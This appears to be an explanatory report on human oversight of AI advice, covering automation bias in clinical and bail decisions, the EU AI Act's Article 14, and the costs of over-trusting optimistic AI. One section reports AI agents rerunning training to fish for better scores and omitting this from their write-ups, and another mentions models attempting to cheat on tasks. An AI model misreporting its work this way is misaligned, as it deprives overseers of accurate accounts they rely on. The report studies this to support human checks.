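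The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and only 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The residents saw misleading estimates in about half their cases, and the errors were large. Advanced residents gave these estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, so they had noticed that something was wrong. Errors would be much harder to notice if the AI were usually right and occasionally four points too low. The result is also uncertain because there were only ten advanced residents.

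The evidence that explanations protect people from wrong AI recommendations is weak. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave their own answer to a case, saw a model's answer and then saw its reasoning. When the model's answer was misleading, adding the reasoning did not reduce the harm, but the margins of error are extremely wide, so the study can't show whether the reasoning helped or hurt slightly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

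One likely reason is that a model's explanation usually supports its answer, whether or not the answer is right. An explanation is more useful when it contains something the approver can check elsewhere, such as "two of 31 similar systems failed, and here are the incident reports," than when it offers only "the risk is 6% because the design is mature." According to the same review, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which is a particular concern for large projects.

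Most of these experiments used written cases in which nobody could be hurt, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the AI, but we would expect the same result if the physicians had mostly ignored it.

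### A judge with a risk score

Court decisions make it easier to study the harm of overstated risk, because a needless restriction falls on a particular person. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At about 1,900 hearings, a judge decided whether an arrested person could go home on a promise to return or had to post cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk tool, which uses a fixed formula based on age and criminal history rather than a language model.

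Trials like this can't show whether a person who had to post bail would have behaved well without it, just as an approval process can't show whether a rejected project would have failed. Random assignment partly solves this, because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well without bail. If the judge releases fewer of these people without bail in one group, the judge must have demanded bail needlessly more often in that group.

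Seeing the tool's recommendation made little difference to the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with it in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, and imposed cash bail about a quarter of the time either way. The share of wrong decisions didn't change. Following the tool automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because the tool would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model making the decisions alone also did worse than the judge.

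So the judge's freedom to disagree protected people from a tool that was too pessimistic.

### When an AI reports on its own work

An approver may also have to rely on an AI agent's account of its own work, such as a safety test of a new model. Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, even after they have finished, and their written reports can also overstate how well they did.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method, giving each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by people, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, and only 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements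 that broke the spirit of the task. Fable's method achieved no real improvement.

Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method several chances to get a good score by luck. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised this would inflate the scores, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both also described methods at length without making clear that those methods did little or came from earlier work. The write-ups were misleading because of what they left out, though Owen and Bye note that their statements weren't directly untrue.

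A similar omission could easily reverse an approval decision. Suppose a system fails in 12% of situations, the highest acceptable rate is 10%, and each test covers 50 randomly chosen situations. One test has a 27% chance of showing a failure rate below 10%. If an agent runs ten tests and reports only the best, the chance that the reported rate is below 10% rises to about 96%, and that rate averages about 5.5%. Every number in the report would still be accurate. Combining all ten tests would usually give a failure rate within three percentage points of the true 12%.

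Each of the omissions that Owen and Bye found suggests a check that doesn't depend on the agent's account:

| What the write-up obscured | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Count every run in the computer logs, then repeat the final method several times |
| Slower training | Compare the methods after equal running time |
| A new component that does little | Remove it and measure the result again |
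| Borrowed ideas | Search earlier work and read the agent's recorded reasoning |

These checks require the code, logs and raw results as well as the report. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own, and that also reviewing the materials behind a paper exposes failures. A second AI could still help by searching the logs, as long as a person confirms what it finds.

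Reviewers also need to know which attempts the evaluator counted and how it scored them. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if it left them out. An approver who saw only one of these figures would not know how much it depended on that choice.

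### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of medicine, hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. The requirement usually won't cover a manager who asks an ordinary chatbot about a building budget.

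The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
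- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. It sets no such rule for risk estimates. It also does not require approvers to make their own estimate first, or set a minimum accuracy for the person and the AI together.

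The article does not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

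Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, given that physicians with 20 hours of training still followed wrong advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems. This matters because a provider can explain automation bias in the instructions, but the hospital decides how long a doctor has to review a case.

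*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes compliance tests that regulators could use, from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a warning and an override button exist. An experiment could insert wrong risk estimates into practice cases, as the clinical trials did, and measure how often reviewers catch them.

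### Stronger or weaker oversight

One argument for AI advice is that unaided approvers are often inconsistent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study that compared judges' release decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The review also cites an estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Accurate risk estimates could help decision-makers apply the same threshold to every case. They could also help less experienced people. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that newer staff gained most.

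The opposing argument is that a person who approves whatever the AI recommends provides no real check. The organisation may then take more risk than it would have without AI, because it believes somebody has reviewed the decision. This danger is greatest when the approver has no information besides the AI's report.

Average accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because the two kinds of mistake can have very different costs. Suppose an approver reviews 100 projects, of which ten are dangerous. Approving a dangerous project costs $10 million and rejecting a safe one costs $1 million. The AI in this example tends to understate risk:

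| | Approver alone | Approver with an optimistic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects approved | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Safe projects rejected | 27 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Correct decisions | 71% | 86% |
| Total cost of mistakes | $47 million | $59 million |

The AI makes the approver right more often but leaves the organisation worse off. The organisation can notice this only if it counts wrongly approved and wrongly rejected projects separately. Wrong rejections are hard to count, because nobody learns whether a rejected project would have failed. The organisation could instead test its approvers on old projects with known outcomes, with and without the AI's estimate.
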